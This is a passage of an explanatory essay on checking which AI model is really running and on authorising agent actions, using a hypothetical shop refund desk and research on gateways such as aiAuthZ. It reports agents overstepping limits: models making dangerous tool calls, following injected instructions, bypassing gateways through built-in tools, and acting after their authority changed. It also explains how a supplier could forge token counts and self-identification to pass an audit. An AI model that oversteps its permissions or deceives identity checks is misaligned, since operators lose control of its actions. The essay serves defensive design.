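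A more basic limitation of token counts is that they cannot distinguish models that use the same tokenizer. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash all share one, so Stage 2 cannot tell them apart, even though Flash has a new internal design. Replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family is one of the cheapest substitutions a supplier can make, and it could pass this stage.

### Forging the counts

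Token counts also come from the supplier, so Xi tested what would happen if the supplier falsified them. The test service claimed to run GLM-5.3 but sent every request to Kimi, a model from another company, Moonshot AI. It then replaced Kimi's token counts with the ones GLM-5.3 would have reported. Stage 2 accepted the service as GLM-5.3 because the forged counts matched the genuine model's for every text. Without the forgery, it would have rejected the service, since Kimi's real counts in the live version of the test differed from GLM-5.3's by three to nine tokens, depending on the text.

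The audit detected the deception in Stage 3, when the auditor asked the model what it was and it answered that it was Kimi, from Moonshot AI. This contradicted the Stage 2 result, and the audit treats such a contradiction as an alarm.

Comparing independent kinds of evidence is a good idea, but this alarm depended on the supplier overlooking something easy to fix. A supplier that can rewrite token counts can also instruct Kimi to call itself GLM, or replace the word "Kimi" in its replies. Ox Alpha's operator had already shown that a service can stop a model from identifying itself. The experiment therefore shows that the cross-check catches a careless forger, but it did not test a forger who had read the description of Stage 3.

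In a second experiment, Xi simulated a supplier that started with GLM-5.3 and later switched to another model without changing the name or forging the counts. The difference in counts from a genuine GLM-5.3 was zero until the switch, then varied between −7 and 23 in the live test with GPT-4o-mini. Regular checks need few resources and would catch a supplier that switches to a different model family without forging the counts.

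### Credentials for the running program

The refund desk also has to check the identity of programs that contact it, such as one that claims to be reviewer-v3 and asks for $4,800. The desk cannot practically ask every requester 120 questions about random numbers. Even if it did, an impostor could forward the questions to the real reviewer-v3 and return its answers.

A credential can provide evidence about the request itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived credentials. Before issuing one, an identity service checks properties of the program asking for it. The desk can then verify that the requester holds a credential issued to the shop's approved refund program, if the desk trusts the identity service and the server administrators.

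A program's credential is much better evidence than a fingerprint for deciding whether to act on a request, but it identifies the program rather than the model. Otsuka and colleagues write that the credential "authenticates the container and not the content". If an engineer loads new weights into the approved program, or the program starts calling another company's model, the credential can remain valid. The desk would then know which program had asked for the money but not which model had made the decision.

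### Hashes and attested hardware

An organization that runs the model on its own servers can check the weights by computing a hash, a short value derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the hash of the file it tested. If the hash function is secure, changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The organization has to trust the machine that computes the hash and the record of the approved hash. It also has to make sure the program loads the file that was checked.

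A hash is much less useful when it comes from a remote supplier, because anyone can copy the right value into a reply. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. Even a verified hash covers only the weights, so it would not reveal that somebody had rewritten reviewer-v3's instructions or given it another payment tool.

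Hardware attestation can extend the check to a remote machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and measure the software loaded there. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the server's operator cannot read. If the measured program also hashes the weights before loading them and includes that hash in the signed report, a customer can compare the measurement and the hash with the values it expects. The customer's connection must also end inside the protected area. Otherwise the supplier could show a report from the right model and send the work to a different one.

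The customer no longer has to trust the supplier about which weights are running, but it must trust the chip maker, the design of the protected area and whoever inspected the measured program. It also needs a reliable reference value for the weights. Anyone can compute this value for an open model, but for a proprietary model it has to come from its developer.

According to Bruckner, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* turned to hardware attestation because ordinary variation in a model's replies can make simple output comparisons unreliable. Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that attested serving, or running open weights oneself, would remove the question of where a reply came from. That is roughly right for the weights, but attestation would catch a change like the one they suspect with Gemini-2.5-flash only if the measured program also fixed or reported the reasoning settings.

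For the refund desk, the practical choice depends on who runs the model. If the shop runs it, a hash of the weights and a credential for the program together provide good evidence with little effort. If a hosting company runs it and offers no attestation, the shop relies on the company's word, backed by occasional fingerprint and token tests that a similar model may pass.

### When the model behind a name changes

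Checking identity once is not enough, because the hosting company might announce an improved version of reviewer-v3 and keep the name. This would involve no forgery, but the trials that justified reviewer-v3's $5,000 limit tested the old weights.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it, and distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The trial results for the old reviewer-v3 are still valid because they accurately record what happened, but they do not apply to the new weights. When evidence stops applying, the system reassesses what the agent may do, within a limit set by the person or organisation responsible for the agent.

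Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. Replacing the model with one that the existing evaluation did not cover reduced the agent's authority. The paper gives no figures for that test, but it does for one in which the model stayed the same and the market moved into conditions that the evaluation had not covered. The largest order the agent could handle fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could no longer trade live on its own. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. The amounts came from the policy chosen for the test. In another test, a more permissive policy allowed orders of up to $5,000 after the same kind of change.

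Approvals can also become outdated when an agent's authority changes. The prototype numbers each version of the agent's authority and records the current number with every approval. In a separate test, an action received approval under version 1, and then the agent's authority shrank, which started version 2. When the agent tried to use the old approval, the gateway rejected it before contacting the broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme left the version number and the existing approval unchanged.

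The refund desk could likewise attach the $5,000 limit to the tested weights and instructions instead of the name "reviewer-v3". It would treat a new version like any other model until the shop had tested it. Any large refund that the old version had approved but the desk had not yet paid would need a fresh decision.

All of this depends on the desk finding out about the change. Shajari acknowledges that an unobserved change can leave the earlier authority in force, and that version numbers cannot help until the system has registered the change. A shop that hashes its own weights whenever the program loads them can detect a replacement before the new model approves any refunds. If a shop instead tests its hosting company once a week, an untested model could approve refunds of up to $5,000 for seven days, or longer if the replacement belongs to the same family and the test misses it.

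## How can authorisation be built so that a forged name gains nothing?

The software around the model should look up permissions for the authenticated principal, never for a name in the request. A principal is the person, program or model on whose authority the system acts. The refund desk breaks this rule in its first line, and the fix is short.

```
# Before
limit = LIMITS.get(request.model, 50)          # "reviewer-v3" has 5000
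if request.amount <= limit: pay(request)
else: hold(request)

# After
principal = authenticate(request.credential)   # None if the check fails or cannot finish
limit = LIMITS.get(principal, 50)
if request.amount <= limit: pay(request)
else: hold(request)
```

The repaired desk never reads the model field. A stranger who types "reviewer-v3" there has no valid credential, so `authenticate` returns `None` and the ordinary $50 limit applies. The limit would be the same if they typed "drafter-v1" or left the field blank. The decision now depends only on the authenticated principal and the requested action, so a forged name, though as easy to enter as before, cannot change it. The shop can keep the field for its logs, where a mismatch between the claimed name and the authenticated principal is worth investigating.

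The rule has to cover every identity that affects the decision. ServiceNow's platform authenticated the connecting program but not the person. Some companies still ask for names without proof. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests. The magazine compares this to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. Any program can send the snippet or leave it out.

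### What aiAuthZ signs

Security now depends on `authenticate`. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one way to build it for AI agents that take requests from several people. aiAuthZ is an authorisation gateway, a program outside the model that must approve each action before it runs. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway and has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system.

Suppose the shop's staff request refunds by chatting with an agent. Dana, the manager, is an owner, and Lee, a new assistant, is a member. When Dana sends a message, her chat software computes a signature from the message and her key with HMAC-SHA256, a standard method. The gateway has a copy of the key, so it can compute the signature too and check that the two match. Nobody can feasibly produce the right signature without the key. The signature covers five fields.

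| Signed field | What the signature prevents |
|---|---|
| User identifier | Relabelling the message as another user's |
| Session identifier | Moving the message into a different conversation |
| Hash of the message's content | Changing the wording, such as an amount or order number |
| Nonce, a random value for one use only | Passing off a copy as a new message |
| Timestamp | Saving the message and presenting it later as fresh |

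The gateway makes three checks. The timestamp must fall within a set window, 300 seconds by default. The signature must match. The nonce must be new, and the gateway looks it up and records it in a single step so that two copies of a message arriving together cannot both pass. The gateway can delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass the timestamp check, which keeps the list of nonces short.

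The first verified message in a session ties the session to its sender, and the gateway then rejects messages in that session from anyone else. Each new verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time. To use a tool, the agent must quote the active message's identifier. The gateway then takes the user's identity from its own record of that message, and the agent has no way to supply an identity itself.

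### Deny by default

Once the gateway has identified who sent the active message, it checks whether that person is authorised for the action. As in Saltzer and Schroeder's allowlist, each tool has a list of roles that may use it, and the gateway denies any tool that the policy does not mention.

A permitted tool can still do harm if the agent uses it on the wrong target, so the gateway also checks the arguments (the details passed with each tool call). Its rules can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data written. For example, a member may have permission to fetch web pages, but if the list of approved addresses is empty, the agent cannot send company data to an outside site. Finally, the gateway limits how often the agent may use each tool.

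None of the argument rules Kodathala lists caps an amount of money. The shop could write such a rule, or give the agent one tool that cannot refund more than $50 and another, reserved for owners, that can refund larger amounts.

### A forged message and a replayed one

Lee wants the shop to send $4,800 to a friend. He writes, "Dana here, please refund $4,800 on order 1182," and signs the message with his own key. The message passes all three checks because it did come from Lee. The model may treat the claim as true. But when the agent calls the large-refund tool, the gateway finds that Lee sent the active message and denies the call with the reason `role_not_in_allowlist:member`.

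Lee tries again with Dana's user identifier in the message. The gateway computes the signature with Dana's key, gets a different value from the one Lee sent, and rejects the message.

Lee then captures a genuine message in which Dana asked for a $4,800 refund at 10:00. If he resends it at 10:02, the timestamp and signature pass, but the gateway rejects it because it has already seen the nonce. If he resends it at 10:06, the timestamp is too old. If he changes the nonce or the timestamp, the signature no longer matches. He could do slightly better by intercepting the message before it arrives and delivering it himself, but the gateway would then receive Dana's own unaltered request, and only once.

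The defence against replay fails if the shop runs two copies of the gateway with separate lists of nonces, because a message already used at one copy would be new to the other. Kodathala warns that such a system would accept replays while its operator believed it was rejecting them.

### Why the agent must not hold the keys

The aiAuthZ gateway runs on infrastructure for which the agent has no credentials, and it keeps the rules, the users' keys and the list of nonces there. If the rules were in files that the agent could edit, like Ash's instructions, an attacker could ask the agent to rewrite them. Many agent programs have their own permission prompts, but Kodathala points out that an attacker who compromises the program also compromises its prompts.

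Systems have long separated the program that requests an action from the component that decides whether to allow it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the usual arrangement, in which an enforcement point intercepts each request and a separate decision point applies the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". One team can then maintain the rules for many programs.

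By default, aiAuthZ decides whether to allow a tool call but leaves enforcement to the agent's runtime, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. If the runtime also holds the password to the payment system, an attacker who controls it can ignore a denial and pay anyway. Kodathala addresses this with a credential broker. The agent has only a placeholder name for the password, and the gateway puts the real password into the call after approving it. This matters more to the refund desk than any other part of the design, because a runtime that ignores a denial no longer has the password it needs to pay.

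The users' keys need the same care. The design assumes that nobody discloses them, but a coding assistant running on its user's laptop may be able to read every file there, including the key. It could then sign messages as that user.

Whoever controls the gateway can also sign as anyone, because it holds a copy of every key. In a dispute over whether Dana approved a refund, the shop would accept the gateway's records, but a court that distrusts the shop might not. Public-key signatures would solve this, since only Dana would hold her signing key, but they take longer to compute and the keys are harder to manage. The gateway links each log entry to a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could still rebuild the chain, unless the shop regularly stores the latest hash somewhere else.

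### What the experiments measured

Kodathala first tested whether models could refuse bad requests without a gateway. Fifteen models faced eight attacks adapted from the incidents in *Agents of Chaos*, with dangerous tools available. Each model faced each attack five times, at different temperatures, and failed if it made the dangerous call even once. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused the fewest, at three each. More expensive models did not reliably refuse more attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, refused four and cost about 20 times as much per case as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

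A fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, completed only four scenarios because of its provider's rate limits, and refused one of them. Counting those four, the models attempted the dangerous action in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario, and the gateway blocked every attempt.

The experiment's design guaranteed the perfect score. Kodathala set the caller's role to non-owner, and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners, so only a programming error could have let the caller use them. Kodathala acknowledges this and presents the benefit as consistency, since the outcome no longer depends on which model the operator chose. That is a real benefit, but because the caller's role was fixed in advance, the experiment did not test whether an attacker could obtain a role with more access.

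A further test hid one instruction to leak data in the middle of logs ranging from about 500 to about 48,000 tokens. Five models made the forbidden call in 12 of 20 trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not make the call with the shortest log but made it with all the longer ones. The gateway blocked all 12 calls, again because it checks only the caller and the action, not the log. By contrast, a safety classifier that read the prompts in the main experiment flagged only four of the eight attacks. The other four looked like ordinary requests and were wrong because of who was asking.

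The evidence for checking identity comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a design to see what each contributes. It used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, seven involving authorisation and two involving excessive use of resources.

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Full aiAuthZ | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on tools and arguments, without user identity | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens, without rules on arguments | 0 of 9 |

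The design without user identity missed five cases in which an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needed, such as a command line. It could not tell the two people apart, so it had to allow the tool for both or deny it to both. The refund desk has the same problem because reviewer-v3 and the forger ask for the same thing.

The scores deserve less weight than the explanation. Kodathala modelled the weaker designs on two published systems, the Open Agent Passport and the Agent Identity Protocol, but rebuilt their logic instead of running the original software. The score of four depends on setting the rebuilt version to allow the disputed tools. If it had denied them to everyone, it would have blocked more attacks but also locked out the owner. As the paper says, the zero mostly reflects a mismatch, because delegation tokens carry authority between programs and need a separate policy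 engine to judge individual actions. Nine cases with fixed rules also can't show how often real attacks would succeed.

Two smaller tests ran the whole system. In one, a model attempted four dangerous calls through a live gateway, which denied them all. In the other, the gateway ran on a separate virtual machine from OpenClaw, the agent framework that Ash used. A non-owner signed a message with their true identity, and the gateway refused the command that followed. Kodathala did not run the full destructive attack, to avoid real damage. The software also passes all 58 tests in its own suite, which covers signatures and nonces, but these are a developer's checks of expected behaviour, not attacks by a determined outsider.

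The gateway also issues a receipt for each accepted message, a QR code containing a signed record of who sent it. Across eight conditions, including screenshots, cropping and heavy compression, 94% of receipts verified on average. None of 25 receipts made with the wrong key verified. Two of the 25 genuine receipts failed even on the untouched image. A failed receipt is therefore a reason to check the log and does not prove forgery.

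Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to answer. An operator would have to add the time each request takes to reach the gateway's machine to the gateway's decision time.

All these results come from one preprint by the system's designer, who has published the code. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with existing defences that run inside the agent's own process, and proposes that comparison as the next experiment. The main argument for a separate machine therefore rests more on reasoning about what an attacker could reach, which seems sound, than on measurement.

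### When the genuine user is the attacker's cover

Suppose Dana asks the agent to deal with the morning's complaints, and one complaint contains hidden instructions to refund $4,900. If the agent follows them, the gateway allows the payment because Dana is an owner and sent the active message. This is the confused deputy problem again. There is no forged identity to detect, so only the rules on arguments can help.

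Kodathala tested this situation with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The test used the benchmark's banking tasks, two models (Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and 20 task-attack pairs per condition. The gateway permitted payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, including two password changes. Kodathala attributes this result to the argument rule and says that any gateway with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

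The seven blocked calls can't be counted as seven prevented thefts, because none of the attacks achieved its goal against either model even with no defence. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, two of 20 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash, slightly worse than with no defence. Two successes are too few to conclude much about spotlighting in general.

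The list of payees also led the gateway to block a legitimate first payment to a new payee. As a result, when nobody was attacking, both models completed 80% of their tasks with the gateway and all of them without it. Kodathala concedes that the gateway made things worse overall for models that already resisted these attacks.

A fixed list would work badly for the refund desk because many of its customers are new. The shop could instead allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the price paid. An injected instruction could still trigger an undeserved refund to a real customer, but it could not send Dana's $4,900 to a stranger.

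Another approach narrows what the user's authority covers. The Biometric Update opinion article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. Her confirmation authorises one agent to submit one request, for one account and one dashboard, and it expires if the agent does not use it. The receiving system accepts the request once. If the reply gets lost and the agent retries, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

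At the refund desk, Dana's confirmation would name order 1182 and $4,800, and the gateway would deny anything else. This would close a gap in aiAuthZ, which checks that Dana sent a recent message but not that the agent's action matches her request. Dana would have to confirm more often, so this method suits large refunds better than $20 ones.

### Tools that go around the gateway

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it. Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent runtimes and left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The models used those tools to perform the sensitive action without calling the gateway. This can happen without malice. In a test described by Biometric Update, an assistant built to file access requests tried to grant the access directly because a tester had mentioned a deadline.

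aiAuthZ offers three protections against this. A checking program scans the runtime's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. An operator can also put the agent on a network whose only exit leads through the gateway. The credential broker provides the strongest protection, since a tool that avoids the gateway finds no passwords to use. The operator has to set up each of them, and a shop that installs aiAuthZ and forgets the built-in command line has gained very little.

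Agents that work through a web browser are harder to contain. South notes that they click buttons as a human would, so they bypass the controls on the interfaces that programs normally use. If Dana stays logged in to the payment website on a machine the agent can operate, the website cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from hers.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

The repaired refund desk pays $50 to anyone. Someone who wants $4,800 can ask for 96 refunds of $50, and the desk will approve each one correctly. Kodathala acknowledges more generally that a series of individually permitted actions can have a result the operator would never have allowed.

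Rate limits help a little. aiAuthZ counts allowed calls to each tool across a whole workspace and refuses further calls above the limit. Rejected calls don't count, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with requests that fail. But small refunds that succeed do count, so a thief who makes enough of them could lock out honest customers as well as steal. The shop would do better to limit the total refunded per order and per payment card, because a thief can't multiply genuine purchases as cheaply as refund requests. Such a limit depends on how much has already been refunded, so it can't be enforced by checking each request on its own.

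### Stolen credentials

A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, so a thief who has copied Dana's key can produce one too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system drove the July 2026 intrusion into the company's infrastructure, and that the intrusion included unauthorised access to several service credentials.

The nonce and time window give no protection here, because the thief can sign new messages. They protect only against someone who has captured an old message but not the key. A similar distinction applies to access tokens, the temporary credentials that many online services issue. Anyone who copies an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft alternative called a WIMSE proof token, which requires a new signature from the legitimate holder's key for each use. A thief can use a stolen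 proof token only if they also have the key.

Since some theft will succeed, the shop also has to limit what a stolen credential can do. The usual method is to give credentials short lifetimes, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in five minutes. South suggests limiting the number of uses as well. If a credential is good for ten refunds, a thief can make at most ten, however long the shop takes to notice. Unused credentials need attention too. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists dormant credentials among the risks, along with identities that remain after an organisation retires an agent. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from attackers.

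### What existing standards supply

The shop can build some of this from existing standards. OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. An extension called Token Exchange lets an agent act for a person without pretending to be that person. South explains that the resulting token names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. The payment service can then apply the agent's limits as well as Dana's and log which of them acted. Many services currently record an agent's actions as the user's. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission.

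These standards work well when one agent acts for one person inside one organisation, but less well when agents pass work along. Suppose Dana's assistant asks a refund agent for help, and the refund agent asks a payment agent. The payment service needs proof that the authority began with Dana and that no agent widened it on the way. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard provides this proof across several steps. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so they cannot automatically check that each agent passed on less authority than it received. Revocation is also difficult. If Dana withdraws her permission, some kinds of token further down the chain may keep working because their holders receive no notice to stop using them.

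Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work as ready for use in identifying programs, but these establish only identity, so permissions must be handled separately. South notes that they also depend on controlling the machines where the programs run. The shop therefore cannot use SPIFFE to identify an agent that a customer runs elsewhere. An early proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force would combine workload identity with OAuth for AI agents. Its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues examined it in April 2026.

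Protocols for connecting agents leave similar gaps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, supports OAuth, but an agent that authenticates to an MCP server gains access to all of the server's tools, with no separate check for each. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which links agents to one another, has each agent publish a card listing its name, operator and skills. The publisher can sign the card to show where it came from, but no third party confirms that its contents are true. A service that grants permissions based on the card's description is therefore still relying on what the agent claims about itself.

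NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments in February 2026. The centre's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work.

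NIST followed with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. aiAuthZ makes the same separation. NIST accepts that current standards do not yet satisfy all ten principles.

NIST says that operators can already issue narrow, temporary tokens that work only at a specified service. With these tokens, the shop can authenticate its own staff and programs and attach the $5,000 limit to reviewer-v3's credential. It has no comparable way to check an agent from a customer or another company, so that agent gets the $50 limit whatever name it gives.

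## What should happen when an identity cannot be established?

The $50 limit covers only small requests from strangers. Suppose a customer's shopping agent asks the refund desk for $4,800 on a genuine order but has no credential the shop can check. The desk can allow the refund, deny it, or escalate it to staff. Each choice will sometimes be wrong, so the shop has to compare how much harm each mistake would do.

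### Comparing the costs

Let p be the share of these requests that carry a forged identity claim. The shop loses L when it grants a forged request and D when it refuses a genuine one, for example because the customer leaves. A review costs R. The reviewer misses a share m of the forgeries and refuses a share f of the genuine requests. The table gives the average cost per request, using invented figures: L = $5,000, D = $40, R = $6, m = 5% and f = 2%.

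| Choice | Average cost | If 2% are forged | If 90% are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | pL | $100.00 | $4,500 |
| Deny | (1 − p)D | $39.20 | $4 |
| Escalate | R + pmL + (1 − p)fD | $11.78 | $231 |

When 2% of identity claims are forged, escalating costs the shop $6 for the review, an average of $5 from forgeries that the reviewer misses, and about 78 cents from refusing genuine customers.

The best choice changes where two of the costs are equal. Allowing and escalating cost the same when p = (R + fD) / (L(1 − m) + fD), which is 6.80 / 4,750.80, or about 0.14%. Escalating and denying cost the same when p = (D(1 − f) − R) / (D(1 − f) + mL), which is 33.20 / 289.20, or about 11.5%. The shop should pay when p is below the first value, escalate when it is between the two, and refuse when it is above the second.

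The range depends heavily on the reviewer. If tired or hurried reviewers missed 20% of forgeries instead of 5%, the upper limit would fall from 11.5% to 3.2%. If a review cost more than $39.20, denial would be cheaper than escalation no matter how few requests were forged. The formula leaves out what honest customers lose by waiting, but a shop could add that loss to R.

### The attacker can change the odds

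A shop can use past fraud to estimate p, the share of unverified requests that are forged, but an attacker can change p in an afternoon. Suppose the desk receives 100 large requests a day without valid credentials, two of them forged. Eleven more forgeries would raise p from 2% to 11.7% (13 of 111), and denying these requests would then cost the shop less than approving them.

With the same figures, each extra forgery costs the shop $5,000 if it allows such requests, $256 if it escalates them and nothing if it denies them. If an attacker sent 900 more forgeries in a day, and reviewers kept their 5% error rate through ten times the usual work, escalating everything would cost about $231,600, mostly from fraud they missed. Denying everything would cost $3,920, the same as before the attack, because the number of honest customers would be unchanged.

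The shop should sort requests by the evidence that comes with them, since p differs greatly between the groups. If it switched to denying all requests whenever forgeries increased, an attacker who wanted to hurt its customers could send a burst of obvious forgeries and have every honest request refused as well.

A signature that fails its check is strong evidence of forgery, because honest software rarely produces one. For that group, p may be 90% or more, and denial costs $4 while review costs $231. A missing credential is much weaker evidence, because many honest customers have never had one the shop would recognise. For them, p may well lie in the range where review is cheapest. In practice, the desk should escalate claims with missing or unfamiliar proof and deny claims whose proof it has checked and found false.

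The repaired code from the refund desk can't apply this rule because its `authenticate` function returns `None` in both cases. To apply it, the code needs the reason authentication failed.

```
status, principal = authenticate(request.credential)
# VALID, FALSE or UNPROVEN; principal is None unless VALID
limit = LIMITS.get(principal, 50)
if request.amount <= limit: pay(request)
elif status == "FALSE": deny(request)
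else: escalate(request)     # hold, and pay nothing yet
```

"FALSE" covers a signature that does not match and a reused nonce. "UNPROVEN" covers a missing credential, a credential from an identity service the shop does not know, and a check that could not finish. The last line also handles the genuine reviewer-v3 when it requests a refund of more than $5,000, because the shop wants staff to approve those.

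An expired credential fits neither group well. Its holder was probably genuine once, and renewing it is the easiest remedy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from a language model, rejects expired or wrongly signed missions but returns a reason code and may request a newly signed one. This lowers D, because an honest sender can fix the problem and try again. For a program that can fetch a fresh credential in a second, D is close to zero and denial is usually better than a $6 review. Escalation is most useful for people, and for outside agents that can't quickly prove who they are.

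A forger who knows that the desk refuses bad signatures will leave the signature out, and his request will go to review with those from honest customers. The rule still prevents him from benefiting from a forged signature, and the reviewer can see that his request is unsigned. The rule does not stop him from sending 900 requests, but a cap of one open review per order would help because he would need a real order for every attempt.

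### The Open Agent Passport, branch by branch

The Open Agent Passport, one of the designs that Kodathala rebuilt for comparison, is stricter. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes it as a specification for checking each tool call an agent makes before the call runs. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. The algorithm runs the following checks in order and stops at the first one that determines the outcome.

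| Check | Result | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Is the passport inactive? | Deny | The shop has suspended reviewer-v3 |
| Is the requested capability missing from it? | Deny | The passport covers reading orders but not refunds |
| Is there no policy for that capability? | Deny | Nobody has written the refund rules yet |
| Is the passport's assurance level too low? | Deny | The holder has verified only an email address, and the policy demands more |
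| Does any rule forbid these details? | Deny | The request is for $7,000 and the limit is $5,000 |
| Does the passport require approval? | Escalate | The shop wants a manager to see the request |
| None of the above | Allow | reviewer-v3 refunds $4,800 |

Five of the seven outcomes are denials. The third is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, with the reason code `oap.fail_closed`. The software also denies a request when a missing or malformed field prevents it from applying the rules. If the whole authorisation service is unavailable, the specification requires denial, although operators may fail open during development or migration. The audit log records when they do.

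The system escalates a request only after the request has passed every other check, so escalation never resolves doubts about identity. The system refuses an agent that has no valid passport or one at too low a level. Refusal is sensible when the agent's owner can easily get a better passport, but it is harsher than the cost comparison supports for a customer who cannot get one, at least while forgeries remain a small share of such requests.

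The order of the checks also affects large refunds. A $7,000 refund request from reviewer-v3 fails the fifth check and never reaches a manager. The shop could raise the limit and turn on the approval setting, but in the published algorithm that setting applies to the whole passport, so a $20 refund would need approval too. Two passports with different limits would avoid the problem.

In March 2026 the escalation branch existed only in the specification. The reference version could issue denials but could not pause for human approval. Uchibeke, whose company develops it, lists this as a limitation and says that operators who need human approval currently build it into their own applications.

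### Suspending an action until an answer arrives

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) defines that pause more fully. In this architecture, one component decides about each action and others enforce the decision on networks, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or denying an action, the system can interrupt an agent in six ways. One of these, called Escalate, saves the agent's state, sends the question to a person or another higher authority, and resumes the agent only when that authority responds. Instead of answering yes or no, a manager might, for example, let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

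Pause and Defer, two of the other interruptions, look similar but handle a missing response differently. Pause waits for a condition and has an optional timeout, after which the agent resumes, although later checks can still stop the action. Defer has a deadline, after which the system decides again. A programmer who used Pause with a two-day timeout for manager approval could easily build a system that, like the desk, pays because nobody objected.

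Tallam gives Escalate no timeout, so a request is never approved just because nobody responds. But an honest customer can be left waiting indefinitely, which amounts to a denial without notice. The shop should add a deadline after which the desk denies the request and tells the customer how to appeal. Tallam measured only the core of the decision component and left testing the whole system with live agents for later, so Escalate is better evidence of what a pause should do than of how well it works in practice.

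In existing agent software, pausing for approval does not always stop other actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can ask for approval before an action runs: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan wrote small programs, without a language model, in which one step contained both an approval request and another action with outside effects. In all five frameworks, the other action ran while the approval request was still pending.

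At the refund desk, an agent might ask a manager to approve $4,800 and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. If the manager refuses, the email has already gone out. Khan also found that, in both versions of LangGraph, actions completed before the pause could run a second time when the agent resumed, so a refund issued just before an approval request could be issued twice.

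How often this happens depends on the plans that models write. When Khan had live models drive unmodified frameworks, the unwanted action ran in 215 of 1,200 runs, and it ran every time a model wrote the risky kind of plan. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear, though injected instructions could still trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every effect until the decision arrives. It stopped all the violations he had measured, provided no action could reach the outside world by another route.

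An approval can also arrive too late to be valid. Suppose a manager approves the $4,800 on Wednesday, but the customer's bank reversed the original charge on Tuesday. The approval was for a debt that no longer existed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out, and in five, it remained in effect after the facts behind it changed.

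He proposes checking authority again when the action takes effect, and tying each approval to one exact action. Shajari's version numbers serve a similar purpose when the agent's own authority changes. Leaving this check to the model works only if something alerts it to the change. Five models that had the authorisation rule mostly took unauthorised actions when they weren't notified of a change, even where they could have looked up the change. Timely notice prevented nearly all of those actions in three of the models and a smaller share in the other two.

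### The case for failing open

A developer called cdot65 argues bluntly for failing open in *Design Decisions*, which describes security scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate". The plugin it discusses sends prompts and responses to a security scanner called Prisma AIRS. If the scanner times out or the plugin crashes, the text goes through, because cdot65 considers blocking a developer's work over an infrastructure fault "unacceptable".

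The comparison of expected losses partly supports this argument. If the desk cannot escalate, allowing has a lower expected loss than denying whenever p is below D / (L + D). That threshold is 0.8% at the refund desk, but it would be much higher where a wrongly allowed action does little damage and an outage leaves a whole team idle. This may be true of a scanner that backs up other defences. The same developer chose the opposite default for a plugin that scans another agent's messages. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* has the plugin block messages when a scan fails, and describes this as exchanging availability for security.

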